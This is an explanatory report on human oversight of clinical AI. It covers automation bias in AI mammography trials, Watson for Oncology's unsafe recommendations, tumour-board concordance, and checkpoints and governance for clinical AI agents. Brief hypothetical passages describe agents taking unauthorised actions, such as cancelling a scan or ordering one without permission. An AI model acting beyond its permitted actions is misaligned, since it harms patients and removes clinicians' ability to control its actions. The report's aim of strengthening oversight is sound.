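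*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation with trainee doctors, counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This probably overstates the bias, because some trainees would have made the same mistake unaided. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a design that can separate errors caused by AI from those readers would have made anyway. Radiologists carried out double reading and consensus discussions without AI, then repeated them with AI at least six weeks later. But half of the mammograms showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening, and people may search differently when cancer is so common.

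### Attempts to reduce the bias

Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). His experiment didn't test any of these.

Warnings alone may not be enough to stop reviewers from following an AI system's errors. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

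Withholding AI advice may be a more promising remedy. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in a review of complacency about automation in healthcare, describe a randomised crossover study from 2023 in which nearly half of the errors that clinicians made with AI assistance were associated with its misleading effect. The researchers then tried withholding the advice, which they called AI suppression, and reported that it reduced errors. To withhold only bad advice, a hospital would need to know when the AI was likely to be wrong, which might be possible for uncertain outputs but not for confident mistakes.

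The clinicians in that study denied that the AI had misled them. A hospital therefore cannot rely on asking its radiologists whether they still look carefully. A reviewer who meets all four conditions of effective review (understanding, time, authority and the ability to intervene) may still not notice her own bias.

### How MASAI, PRAIM and ScreenTrustCAD arranged the reading

Three large studies tested AI in ordinary breast screening. In the MASAI trial in southern Sweden, a computer randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Of the 106,106 who attended, 172 (0.2%) opted out. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

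PRAIM took place at 12 German screening sites, where 119 radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI software. PRAIM is therefore less reliable than a randomised trial, because the cases radiologists read with the software may have differed from those they read without it. The researchers adjusted the main results for who read the images and what the AI had predicted.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram, so the researchers could compare what different combinations of the three would have found in the same women.

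| | MASAI | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reads** | One radiologist if the AI score is 1 to 9, two if it is 10 | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and the AI |
| **Who sees the AI result, and when** | All readers see the score from the start, but see marks on the image only after a first look | Readers using the AI software see a "normal" tag beforehand, or get an alert after passing an image that the AI finds highly suspicious | Nobody until the consensus meeting |
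| **How they settle doubts and disagreements** | A reader can refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists | If either reader is suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist | Two radiologists, who can see the AI result, discuss cases that a reader or the AI has flagged |

In MASAI, the second reader of a high-score image also knew the first reader's decision, as is usual in that region. ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to blind double reading because neither radiologist could see the AI result.

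Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they wanted the AI to influence the radiologists in MASAI and hoped to take advantage of the resulting bias. A radiologist who knows an image has a low score should be less inclined to recall a healthy woman, and one who knows it has a high score should be less inclined to overlook a cancer. This makes sense if the score is reliable, but it makes the radiologist's judgment less independent.

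### Cancers found, recalls and workload

Both MASAI and PRAIM found more cancers with AI:

| | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MASAI, with AI** | 6.4 | 2.1% | 61,248 |
| **MASAI, without AI** | 5.0 | 1.9% | 109,692 |
| **PRAIM, with AI** | 6.7 | 3.7% | At least two per woman |
| **PRAIM, without AI** | 5.7 | 3.8% | At least two per woman |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the MASAI figures, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the adjusted PRAIM figures. MASAI's AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings than the control group and had almost the same number of false alarms (772 compared with 765). The small differences in recall rates in both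 studies could be due to chance.

In ScreenTrustCAD, an AI and one radiologist did about as well as two radiologists and raised fewer false alarms, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Hernström and colleagues report a 4–5% gain in detection for this study and a similar Hungarian one. Pairing the AI with one radiologist would halve the number of initial human readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that two radiologists and the AI did better than two radiologists alone.

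*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) has since reported MASAI's interval cancer rates, which were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* correctly gives the reduction as 12%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

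AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but only about 11 fewer interval cancers occurred, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening round. Finding them earlier may help many women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ, meaning they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade.

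These are good results for MASAI's way of working, though *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown the increase in detection. The results alone do not show that radiologists caught the AI's errors.

### What the radiologists caught

Radiologists in MASAI did not accept every warning from the AI. The researchers told them to recall women whose scores were in roughly the top 1% unless the AI's finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women. In the first part of the trial, 136 of the 189 women they recalled from this group had cancer. Lång and colleagues argue that access to the AI did not cause harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate stayed the same. That rate would rise if radiologists followed false alarms, but not if they overlooked cancers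 because the AI gave them low scores.

There is much less evidence on missed cancers. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. They examined about 5,000 low-score mammograms for each cancer they found. Lång and colleagues assume a speed of 50 mammograms an hour, at which this would take about 100 hours. Staying alert for that long would be hard, and seeing a low score could make it harder.

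The number of visible cancers the radiologists missed in this group is unclear. They found six, which would be 75% of the visible cancers if they missed two, but only 25% if they missed 18. The detection rate would be the same either way because it counts only the cancers they found. The interval cancer rate would eventually include many of the missed cancers, but also cancers with high scores and cancers that nobody could have seen.

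PRAIM allows a more direct, though rough, comparison. The AI analysed every mammogram, but only radiologists using the AI software could see the result:

| Mammograms that the AI tagged "normal" | Number | Cancers found | Cancers found per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reader used the AI software | 154,891 | 20 | 13 |
| Neither reader used it | 107,164 | 25 | 23 |

At the higher rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group instead of 20. A gap like this would be expected if the "normal" tag made them less careful. But the figures are not adjusted for differences between the groups, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 15. For more than half of the AI group, only one of the two readers used the software, so the other could read without its influence.

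Reading times fit the same explanation but do not prove it. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. Mammograms tagged "normal" may be easier to read, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI.

The AI seems to have caught more of the radiologists' errors than they caught of its errors. The software showed an alert when a radiologist judged an image unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious. This happened in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those led to a cancer diagnosis. The second reader would probably have found some of these cancers anyway, but the likely benefit of the alerts is still much larger than the possible loss of 16 cancers among the "normal" images.

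The timing may explain part of the difference. The alert appears after the radiologist has formed an opinion, so it checks her work without influencing her first look. The "normal" tag appears before she starts and may make her check the AI less carefully. A service could hide the tag until she has recorded an opinion, but it would probably lose some of the time the tag saves.

Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women from the "normal" images to find the 20 cancers, or about 95 women for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read these images, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower. Their team includes researchers at Vara, the company that makes the software. The calculation is a serious argument for using fewer human readers, but it assumes that the AI keeps performing as it did in the study. If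 an update made it miss more cancers, a service in which nobody read "normal" images would take longer to notice.

ScreenTrustCAD's radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, so its design is good for learning how well people find cancers that the AI misses. It is less informative about what happens once a screening service adopts the pairing of one radiologist with AI. A lone radiologist who knows that the AI will also read the image might look less carefully, even if its result is hidden. At the consensus meeting, a low AI score could also lead reviewers to clear a woman whom only the radiologist had flagged.

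### How to measure whether reviewers catch AI errors

A screening service needs to know how many visible cancers the AI gave a low score, and how many of those the readers recalled. Kristina Lång, who leads the MASAI trial, told Allegretto that her team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms, which is part of the work needed to measure this. Because the trial assigned women to the two groups at random, the low-score images in each group should contain about the same number of cancers.

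Suppose the low-score images in each group contain 20 visible cancers, and readers find 12 without AI but only six with it. The miss rate rises from 40% to 70%. But two readers checked every woman's images in the control group, while only one checked the low-score images in the AI group. A fairer comparison is with the control group's first readers, who saw neither an AI score nor a colleague's opinion. If they found ten of the 20 cancers, losing the second reader explains two of the six additional missed cancers, and the AI's influence probably explains the other four.

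To count the cancers that readers overlooked, experts have to re-examine the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) did this for 119 women in Switzerland in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Radiologists classed 37 of the cancers (31%) as potentially missed and saw no sign of the other 82. Counting all 119 as readers' errors would have more than tripled the apparent number of misses. Experts who know that a woman developed cancer may also see signs that were not obvious before, so it helps to mix in mammograms from healthy women, as the Polish study of cervical smears did with its slides.

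Cancers that AI misses are rare, so a single centre would need years to collect enough of them to measure how often readers catch them. It could get an answer sooner by adding old mammograms with known cancers to the readers' ordinary work, each with a misleadingly low AI score. If readers caught 120 of 200 added cancers, their true catch rate would probably lie between 53% and 67%. Repeating the test with the scores hidden would show how many of the misses were due to the AI's influence.

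### Loss of skill after working with AI

Hiding the AI result from human reviewers protects their check only if they can still find cancers without help. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues cite a 2025 study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI helped them find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When the doctors worked without it, their detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before they began using it. In 1,000 examinations, that would mean finding adenomas in about 60 fewer patients.

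The study was observational, so it cannot show that using AI caused the decline. The mix of patients may have changed over the same period, or the doctors may have become busier or more tired. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost a habit rather than a skill. A doctor used to on-screen prompts may search less actively without them, but could recover after a few weeks of unaided practice.

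MASAI offers little reassurance on this point because its radiologists kept reading the control group's images without AI. This gave them regular practice that they would lose if a service used AI for everyone. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of AI's safety could lead people to rely on it too much over time.

### What aviation does to keep pilots ready

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Ong and colleagues, three of whom work in Lufthansa's flight safety department, describe how automation made flying safer but left some pilots less able to take over. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic system to control their speed without realising they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft slowed too much to stay in the air and crashed in San Francisco, killing passengers.

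Several aviation practices could be adapted to breast screening:

| Practice in aviation | Possible equivalent in breast screening |
|---|---|
| Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good. | Radiologists read some mammograms without AI. |
| Pilots must train in simulators, for 48 hours every three years in the European Union. | Radiologists practise on cases in which the AI is wrong, then discuss their decisions. |
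| Pilots regularly record altitude, fuel and time to destination and compare them with the flight plan. | Radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI result. |
| Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing reduce it step by step or switch it off. | The service returns to ordinary double reading if the AI's scores change unexpectedly. |

Ong and colleagues also suggest "surprise breaks" from AI and regular tests of clinicians' unaided performance. They would consider keeping AI from trainees who lack basic clinical skills, since people who start with AI may never learn to work without it. This concern fits the finding that inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled. But Ong and colleagues base their proposals on experience in both fields and do not test whether they improve cancer detection.

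A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year could get useful practice by reading 10% of them without AI, but those 500 would contain only about three cancers, far too few to measure her skill. She would also need test sets containing many more cancers. Women whose mammograms were read without AI could miss out on its higher detection rate. The radiologist could avoid that risk and still get the practice by recording her own opinion before looking at the AI result.

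The comparison is also imperfect. Ong and colleagues note that older flight automation had defined limits and standard alerts that could warn pilots when a system reached them. An AI that misses a cancer usually gives no warning, and the radiologist may not learn of the mistake until the woman develops symptoms months or years later. Simulated cases are therefore valuable partly because the radiologist can learn the right answer immediately.

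A service also needs enough radiologists to be able to intervene. MASAI's AI group needed 56% as many readings as the control group. If a service cut its reading staff to match and then had to switch the AI off, it would have little more than half the capacity it needed for double reading, however skilled its remaining radiologists were.

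## Oversight when AI recommends treatment or carries out tasks

An AI's treatment recommendation is harder to check than its reading of a mammogram. If a radiologist doubts a mark the AI made on the image, she can look again, and a biopsy can settle the question within days. An oncologist can check whether the software used the right facts about the patient, but she has no test equivalent to a biopsy, and even years later she may not know whether another treatment would have worked better.

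### Why treatment advice is harder to check

Before surgery for cancer of the oesophagus (the food pipe), for example, British teams may give chemotherapy alone or chemotherapy with radiotherapy, and both are accepted practice. If software recommends chemotherapy alone and the oncologist would have chosen the combination, neither choice is plainly wrong, so their disagreement does not reveal an error the way an overlooked tumour would.

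The outcome may not settle the matter either. If the man's cancer returns after two years, the combination might have prevented that, or the cancer might have returned even sooner with it. He can have only one of the treatments first, so nobody will see what the other would have done.

Researchers address this by comparing large groups. If cancer returned in 40% of patients after one treatment and 35% after another, a randomised trial would need nearly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single hospital could rarely detect such a difference from its own records, especially because its doctors choose treatments based on factors that also affect the outcome.

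A reviewer can catch some errors immediately, such as a wrong cancer stage or a drug that the patient's kidneys cannot tolerate. To catch others, she has to judge the reasons for the recommendation, so she needs to know where it came from.

### The rise and fall of Watson for Oncology

In about 2014, IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Staff entered a patient's details, and the software sorted treatments into recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red). It also showed relevant journal articles.

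The fullest account of how Watson worked is a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Watson's advice came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who told the system how they would treat different kinds of patients. It did not learn from whether patients survived. STAT's reporters watched three specialists decide what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One of the specialists said there was little evidence for any of the options, but they still had to sort them.

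Clinicians' opinions of Watson varied. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, it recommended a chemotherapy that the oncologists had already identified for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. One of them said the articles gave him more confidence, but the system had told him nothing new. Many doctors in India and Southeast Asia said Watson saved time but that differences in medical practice and patients' finances limited its value. A Danish hospital found that Watson agreed with its doctors in only about 33% of cases and decided not to buy it.

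In 2018, STAT reported on internal IBM slide decks from the previous summer. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, IBM's own specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while the company was promoting Watson. The slides attributed the problem partly to training on a few hypothetical cases (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*), but IBM had said the advice drew on data from real patients, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

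Fortune (2018) reported no harm to patients. IBM disputed the account and said 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. But The Daily Beast reported that a doctor at the Jupiter hospital had told IBM, "We bought it for marketing".

Hospitals later withdrew, and IBM discontinued the product and sold its Watson Health division. *Artificial intelligence in oncology: Current status and possibilities*, a review by Roy, Bhoyar and colleagues (2026), attributes this to IBM's failure to show that Watson was useful and safe.

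### The oversight that Watson lacked

Watson's recommendations went to doctors, who could reject them. Their review may have prevented harm, but it was almost the only safeguard. IBM sold the product without first putting it through a clinical trial or independent review. When STAT investigated, all but one of the studies of Watson for Oncology came from paying customers, had IBM staff as authors, or both.

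Doctors also could not see what Watson's advice was based on. Its recommendations came from its training by the New York doctors, not from the articles shown on the screen. An oncologist could read every article carefully and still not realise that a recommendation rested on one hospital's preference. At Jupiter, a doctor described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation".

Watson's advice was also hard to keep current. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, said treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a conference presentation, and Watson could not change so quickly. A doctor using it therefore needed to know when the trainers had last revised the advice for that cancer.

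Hospitals with fewer specialists relied on Watson more heavily, according to Scientific American. Doctors' oversight was therefore probably weakest where Watson's advice had the most influence. A general surgeon who rarely treats lung cancer needs a recommendation more than a lung cancer specialist does, but is less likely to notice a bad one.

### What agreement with a tumour board shows

Most published research on Watson measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched the doctors' choice. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites agreement with an Indian tumour board in 96.4% of lung cancers and 81.0% of colon cancers. Agreement can be lower in some subgroups than overall. In the Shanghai study *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, it was 91% across 250 patients but only 72% for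 stage II rectal cancer.

Agreement rates depend on what counts as a match. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a board's choice as a match if Watson had listed it as either recommended or for consideration. If Watson recommended two options and listed four more for consideration, any of the six would count. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* describes another system, for lung cancer, that matched the recorded treatment exactly in 57% of cases, or 79% including partial matches.

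*The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a Dutch protocol for testing Watson, compares how Watson and the national guideline rate each possible treatment on a scale from −2 to +2. It rejects yes-or-no agreement as an inadequate measure. The ratings can show whether the software ranks the guideline's preferred treatment second or advises against it.

Even exact agreement does not prove that a decision was correct, because the board may be wrong too. Nor does the rate of agreement show whether the AI is more or less accurate than the board. Suppose each of 100 cases had one right answer, the board chose it in 85, and the AI agreed with the board in 90. If the AI disagreed only where the board was right, it would be right in 75 cases. If it disagreed only where the board was wrong, and chose the right answer each time, it would be right in 95.

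Agreement between a board and an AI system is more informative if the board decides before it sees the AI's advice. The review describes a study of OncoDoc2, an older breast cancer system, in which agreement was 72.9% when boards worked without the software and 93.4% when they used it. The software may have improved the boards' decisions, or the boards may have deferred to it.

Disagreement with the software also does not prove that it made a medical error. In one Chinese review, economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement with Watson. A drug is a poor recommendation for a patient who cannot afford it, even if it would be the best choice for someone with insurance.

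### A comparison in four cancer hospitals

Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026), in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, tested a newer system based on language models. It compares a patient's data with American cancer guidelines and drafts a recommendation. The same model then scores the draft for consistency with the guidelines and the patient's data, and the system withholds any draft that scores below 80%. This check can catch some contradictions, but if the system has misread the patient's stage, a draft that fits the wrong stage may still pass.

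The study included 728 patients with newly diagnosed cancer at four regional cancer hospitals. For 149 of them, a non-specialist doctor decided with the AI's help. The researchers followed the other 579 to see whether their treatment plans changed:

| Who decided | Patients at the start | Average decision time | Plans changed by six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour board | 226 | 15.6 minutes | 51 of 203 (25.1%) |
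| AI | 206 | 2.1 minutes | 45 of 197 (22.8%) |
| Tumour board and AI | 147 | 4.9 minutes | 20 of 129 (15.5%) |

When a board and the AI disagreed, the board reconsidered the case. This is sensible, but Ivashchuk and Hovornyan do not report how often it happened, why the two disagreed or which view prevailed. The study therefore cannot show whether the AI corrected the boards or vice versa.

Changed plans are also an uncertain measure of quality, since a good plan may have to change if the tumour does not shrink, and a bad one may go unquestioned. The researchers did not analyse why plans changed. Boards with AI decided in less than a third of the usual time, possibly because the AI had organised the case well or because members examined it less closely.

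Ivashchuk and Hovornyan report that plans changed significantly less often with the board and AI together than with either alone, and that the results for AI alone and the board alone did not differ significantly. But they do not describe random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study also excluded patients who were over 60, had other serious illnesses or had doubts about AI. The patients' average age was under 38, far younger than most people with cancer. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan name GPT-5.1 as the model, but it did not exist when the study period began in January 2023, and they do not explain what produced the earlier recommendations.

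The evidence is weakest for the non-specialist doctors. After six months, 33 of the 34 still taking part rated the AI good or very good for treatment planning. But these ratings don't show whether patients benefited, and the paper gives no figures for how often their plans changed. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan acknowledge that these doctors find the AI's advice much harder to evaluate because they have no colleagues to discuss it with.

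### What a model can reveal about past decisions

A model trained on a board's past decisions can show what the board has tended to do, but not which treatment is best. Researchers at University Hospital Southampton trained one on decisions about 893 patients with oesophageal cancer between 2010 and 2022. They could test how much age mattered, for example, by shuffling the patients' ages at random and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting their treatment.

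Webb, Thavanesan and colleagues (2026), in *Health care professionals’ perceptions of machine learning based clinical decision support systems*, then compared the model with what 60 clinicians in Britain and Ireland said they weighed:

| Factor | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to distant organs, and general fitness | Among the most important | Among the most important |
| Age | Ninth | Third |
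| Gender | In nobody's top ten | More important than any single other illness |
| Heart failure and dementia | More than 97% considered them important | Very little importance |
| Diabetes without complications | The least important other illness | The third most important other illness |

The model is probably less reliable than the board when a patient has dementia. Only 1.1% of the patients, about ten people, had dementia, so the model had little data to learn from. A board should overrule such a model if it recommends major surgery without accounting for a patient's severe dementia.

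The disagreement about age is more awkward for clinicians because British guidelines do not base treatment for this cancer on age. Clinicians may use age as a rough sign of fitness, and Webb and colleagues suggest that its influence may be partly subconscious.

Suppose two equally fit patients have the same stage of cancer, but one is 58 and the other 78. The model predicts surgery only for the younger patient, and a board member objects that age should not decide treatment. The board could then check whether it had offered surgery less often to fit patients over 75, and whether its notes gave a medical reason. If it had done so without a recorded medical reason, the objection would have exposed an inconsistency in the board's own practice. If the board had shared the model's tendency that day, no disagreement would have prompted the check.

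The survey cannot establish that this happened in Southampton. Only about 6–8% of the clinicians invited took part, and most of those who did worked elsewhere, so some of the differences may reflect differences between hospitals rather than gaps between what clinicians say and what they do. It would be a stronger test to have members of the Southampton board rank the factors themselves.

The model omits some considerations. It leaves out the patient's preference because teams often do not know it when they first discuss a case. Although 88% of clinicians considered this preference important, only 69% said their teams routinely discussed it. Software trained on decisions made without knowing the patient's preference could agree with the board every time and still recommend an operation the patient does not want.

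### What health professionals expect of agents

A recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas an AI agent can carry out several steps itself, using tools such as record searches, calculators and ordering systems. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026.

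Participants were generally more comfortable with agents that arrange appointments or write documentation than with agents that carry out tasks requiring clinical judgement. In cancer care, these two kinds of task can be hard to separate, because an administrative mistake, such as booking a scan for the wrong week, may delay the start of treatment.

Many participants expected to save time on paperwork but to spend some of that time checking the agent. One nurse thought she might never feel finished, because the system would keep running after she completed her own work. Participants also expected to remain responsible for what an agent did. Another worry was that staff would "stop questioning the system because it usually works".

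The interviews did not focus on cancer, and few participants had experience with agents. Volunteers may also have been unusually interested in AI, and the researchers' briefing on agents may have influenced their answers. The study helps identify possible problems but cannot show how common they will be.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Mache and colleagues conclude from the interviews and earlier research that someone overseeing an agent may need to see more than an explanation of its final answer, including what it has already done, what it plans to do next, and when it will stop or ask for help.

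The reviewer needs to see what the agent has already done because those actions may have affected the patient. Even a well-written summary of the case may not mention that the agent cancelled a scan it had classified as a duplicate. The reviewer also needs to see what the agent is due to do next, because she can prevent a mistaken order only before the agent sends it.

An agent's stopping conditions determine what happens if the reviewer does not respond. If the agent waits for her approval, an unread message delays the case. If it proceeds after 24 hours without a reply, an unread message has the same effect as approval.

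Small errors can also accumulate. If an agent completes each of eight steps correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all eight right about 85% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the final document may not know which earlier step to question.

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, propose that hospitals specify which actions an agent may take, where it must stop and whom it should alert when a case is outside its limits. They would count an unauthorised action as a failure even if it was medically appropriate. This is a sound rule, because an agent that orders a useful scan without permission could order a harmful treatment in the same way. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it in patients.

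### An agent that prepares a tumour board case

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent to prepare the case of a 69-year-old woman with oesophageal cancer for Thursday's tumour board. The agent can read records and write drafts but cannot order tests or send letters, so it would be at the second of the three levels of staged autonomy described earlier.

| Task | What the agent does | Who checks it | When the agent must stop |
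|---|---|---|---|
| Collect records | Lists reports and appointments with their dates | The board coordinator confirms the patient's identity and looks for missing records | A document may belong to someone else |
| Summarise the case | Drafts the cancer stage, with links to the reports | The radiologist and pathologist confirm or correct it | Two reports conflict |
| Fill gaps | Drafts a request for a missing test | The oncologist sends, changes or deletes it | Nobody has approved the request |
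| Compare options | Lists guideline options and its reasons for rejecting others | Board members record their own choice before they see the list, then decide together | No guideline fits the patient |
| Prepare follow-up | Drafts a referral and a letter | The oncologist talks to the patient, then sends or changes them | The patient has not agreed to the plan |

If the system also logs each check, the oversight is explicit. The board discussion adds a check, because members have to justify their choice to one another.

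On Monday, the agent finds an early September scan that shows no spread and a later scan from another hospital that shows a suspicious spot in the liver. It stops and alerts the radiologist, who examines both and recommends a biopsy. Without this stopping rule, the agent might have used the earlier scan and listed treatments for cancer that had not spread. The board might then have planned a major operation that was unlikely to cure her.

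If the agent had never found the second scan, no conflict would have triggered the rule. The coordinator might still catch the omission by noticing that the agent's list shows a scan appointment with no matching report, so the list has to include appointments as well as documents.

By Tuesday, the oncologist's screen shows that the agent has read 14 documents and drafted a test request but not sent it. It also shows that the agent will wait for the biopsy result before comparing treatments, and will mark the case as incomplete if the result has not arrived by noon on Wednesday. She can therefore arrange for the board to discuss the patient the following week, instead of finding out on Thursday that the case is not ready.

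These checks take time. A surgeon in the survey by Webb and colleagues reported discussing 40 patients in 90 minutes at team meetings, or just over two minutes each. If the checks before and after the meeting took ten minutes per patient, they would add nearly seven hours of staff time per meeting. The agent would then have to save more than ten minutes of preparation per case to reduce the team's work overall. In the four-hospital study, preparation took longer with AI (26.9 minutes) than without it (21.3 minutes).

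A busy hospital might therefore want to replace the checkpoints with one signature at the end. The oncologist would then receive a finished case and could miss the conflict between the scans unless she checked the original reports.

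## What makes a hospital's AI governance credible

If a busy hospital wants to replace several checks on an AI agent with a single signature, someone has to decide whether to allow it. Many hospitals give such decisions to an AI governance committee, which reviews tools before staff use them and should monitor how they perform afterwards. Doctors and patients rarely see this work. The doctors in Singapore who felt reassured by their institution's backing mostly assumed that it had tested the X-ray software properly. To judge whether such an assumption is safe, outsiders need to know what the committee can do and what it has done, not just that it exists.

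### Memorial Sloan Kettering's first year

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence governance in oncology* (Stetson, Choy and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first published accounts of AI governance in a cancer centre. It describes the first year of the AI Governance Committee at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, whose doctors trained Watson for Oncology. The committee registered and monitored 26 AI models, including language models, and two pilots of ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. It also reviewed 33 nomograms, which are charts or calculators that turn a few facts about a patient, such as tumour size and grade, into a probability, such as the chance that the cancer will return.

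Nomograms are easy to overlook because they are simple and doctors have used them for years. But a nomogram based on patients treated 15 years ago may overstate the risk for a woman who will receive a newer drug, and a committee that reviews only new products would never examine it.

The committee grew out of a task force on AI. Natalia Summerville, the hospital's director of decision intelligence, told Becker's Healthcare that the task force's governance group consulted lawyers, technologists and clinicians who work on ethics. Model owners now register their systems, and staff assess the risks. The hospital wants regular contact with the owner of every model it rates medium or high risk.

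The committee's questions depend on where a model is in its life cycle. The hospital first adapted a life-cycle scheme from Duke Health and now has its own, called iLEAP. Before a pilot, the model's owner must present a detailed plan to the committee, including how the hospital will monitor the model once it is in use. The committee asks different questions when a model moves from design into development, so it can suggest changes early.

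Ivashchuk and Hovornyan describe the governance models that cancer centres have proposed as covering legal, ethical, adoption and performance questions. For software that predicts which patients will die within a year, a committee might ask:

- whether the hospital may use patients' records for this purpose
- whether a prediction could lead doctors to stop treatment too soon
- whether oncologists will look at the prediction at all
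- whether it is accurate for this hospital's patients

Selected models get a quicker review, which Stetson and colleagues call an "Express Pass". If a full review took 20 hours, reviewing 26 models would take 520 hours, but only 264 if 16 of them qualified for a four-hour review. Owners may describe their models as low-risk to qualify, so someone else should decide which review a model gets. A model should also lose its Express Pass if its use changes, for example if doctors start using a nomogram meant for surgical patients to decide who should have surgery.

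The paper includes two case studies of individual models. In a webinar on the programme, Stetson used case studies to compare building a model with buying one, according to the Scottsdale Institute's *Responsible AI Governance in Oncology at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center* (2025). The choice affects oversight because a hospital can inspect the code and data of a model it builds, but its committee then has to judge colleagues' work. With a purchased model, the hospital can be more detached but may see only what the contract allows, and the vendor can change the product in an update.

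Once a model is in use, the hospital monitors its safety, including adverse events and drift (changes in the model's performance as patients, data or practice change). Drift is a particular problem in oncology because treatments change so often, a concern participants raised at a workshop covered in MedTech Spectrum's *National Academies outlines policy priorities for AI in cancer care*. The hospital also checks whether staff use each tool and whether it achieves its purpose. If a tool is meant to help nurses send patients home sooner, for example, the average stay should get shorter.

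Summerville did not mention measuring whether clinicians notice a tool's mistakes. Without that measurement, heavy use could look like success even if radiologists had stopped checking the output. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) want hospitals to check after deployment that human review, like their other safety measures, works as intended.

### Who can say no at Duke and Stanford

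American health systems differ on who decides whether to use an AI tool. Parker, Economou and Silcox worked with six health systems and interviewed others for *AI Governance in Health Systems*. Some committees can veto a tool, while others only advise and leave the decision to executives or the person whose budget pays for it. If a committee advises against a tool that decision-makers consider a priority, they may ask the committee to help reduce the risks instead of rejecting the tool. A manager who has promised savings from the tool has a reason to prefer going ahead, even when the committee thinks the risks are too high.

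Joyce and colleagues focus mainly on how Duke Health's programme responds when something goes wrong. A clinical owner and a model owner are accountable for each AI tool. Duke has added an AI flag to the system that staff already use to report safety incidents, so they do not have to learn a new one.

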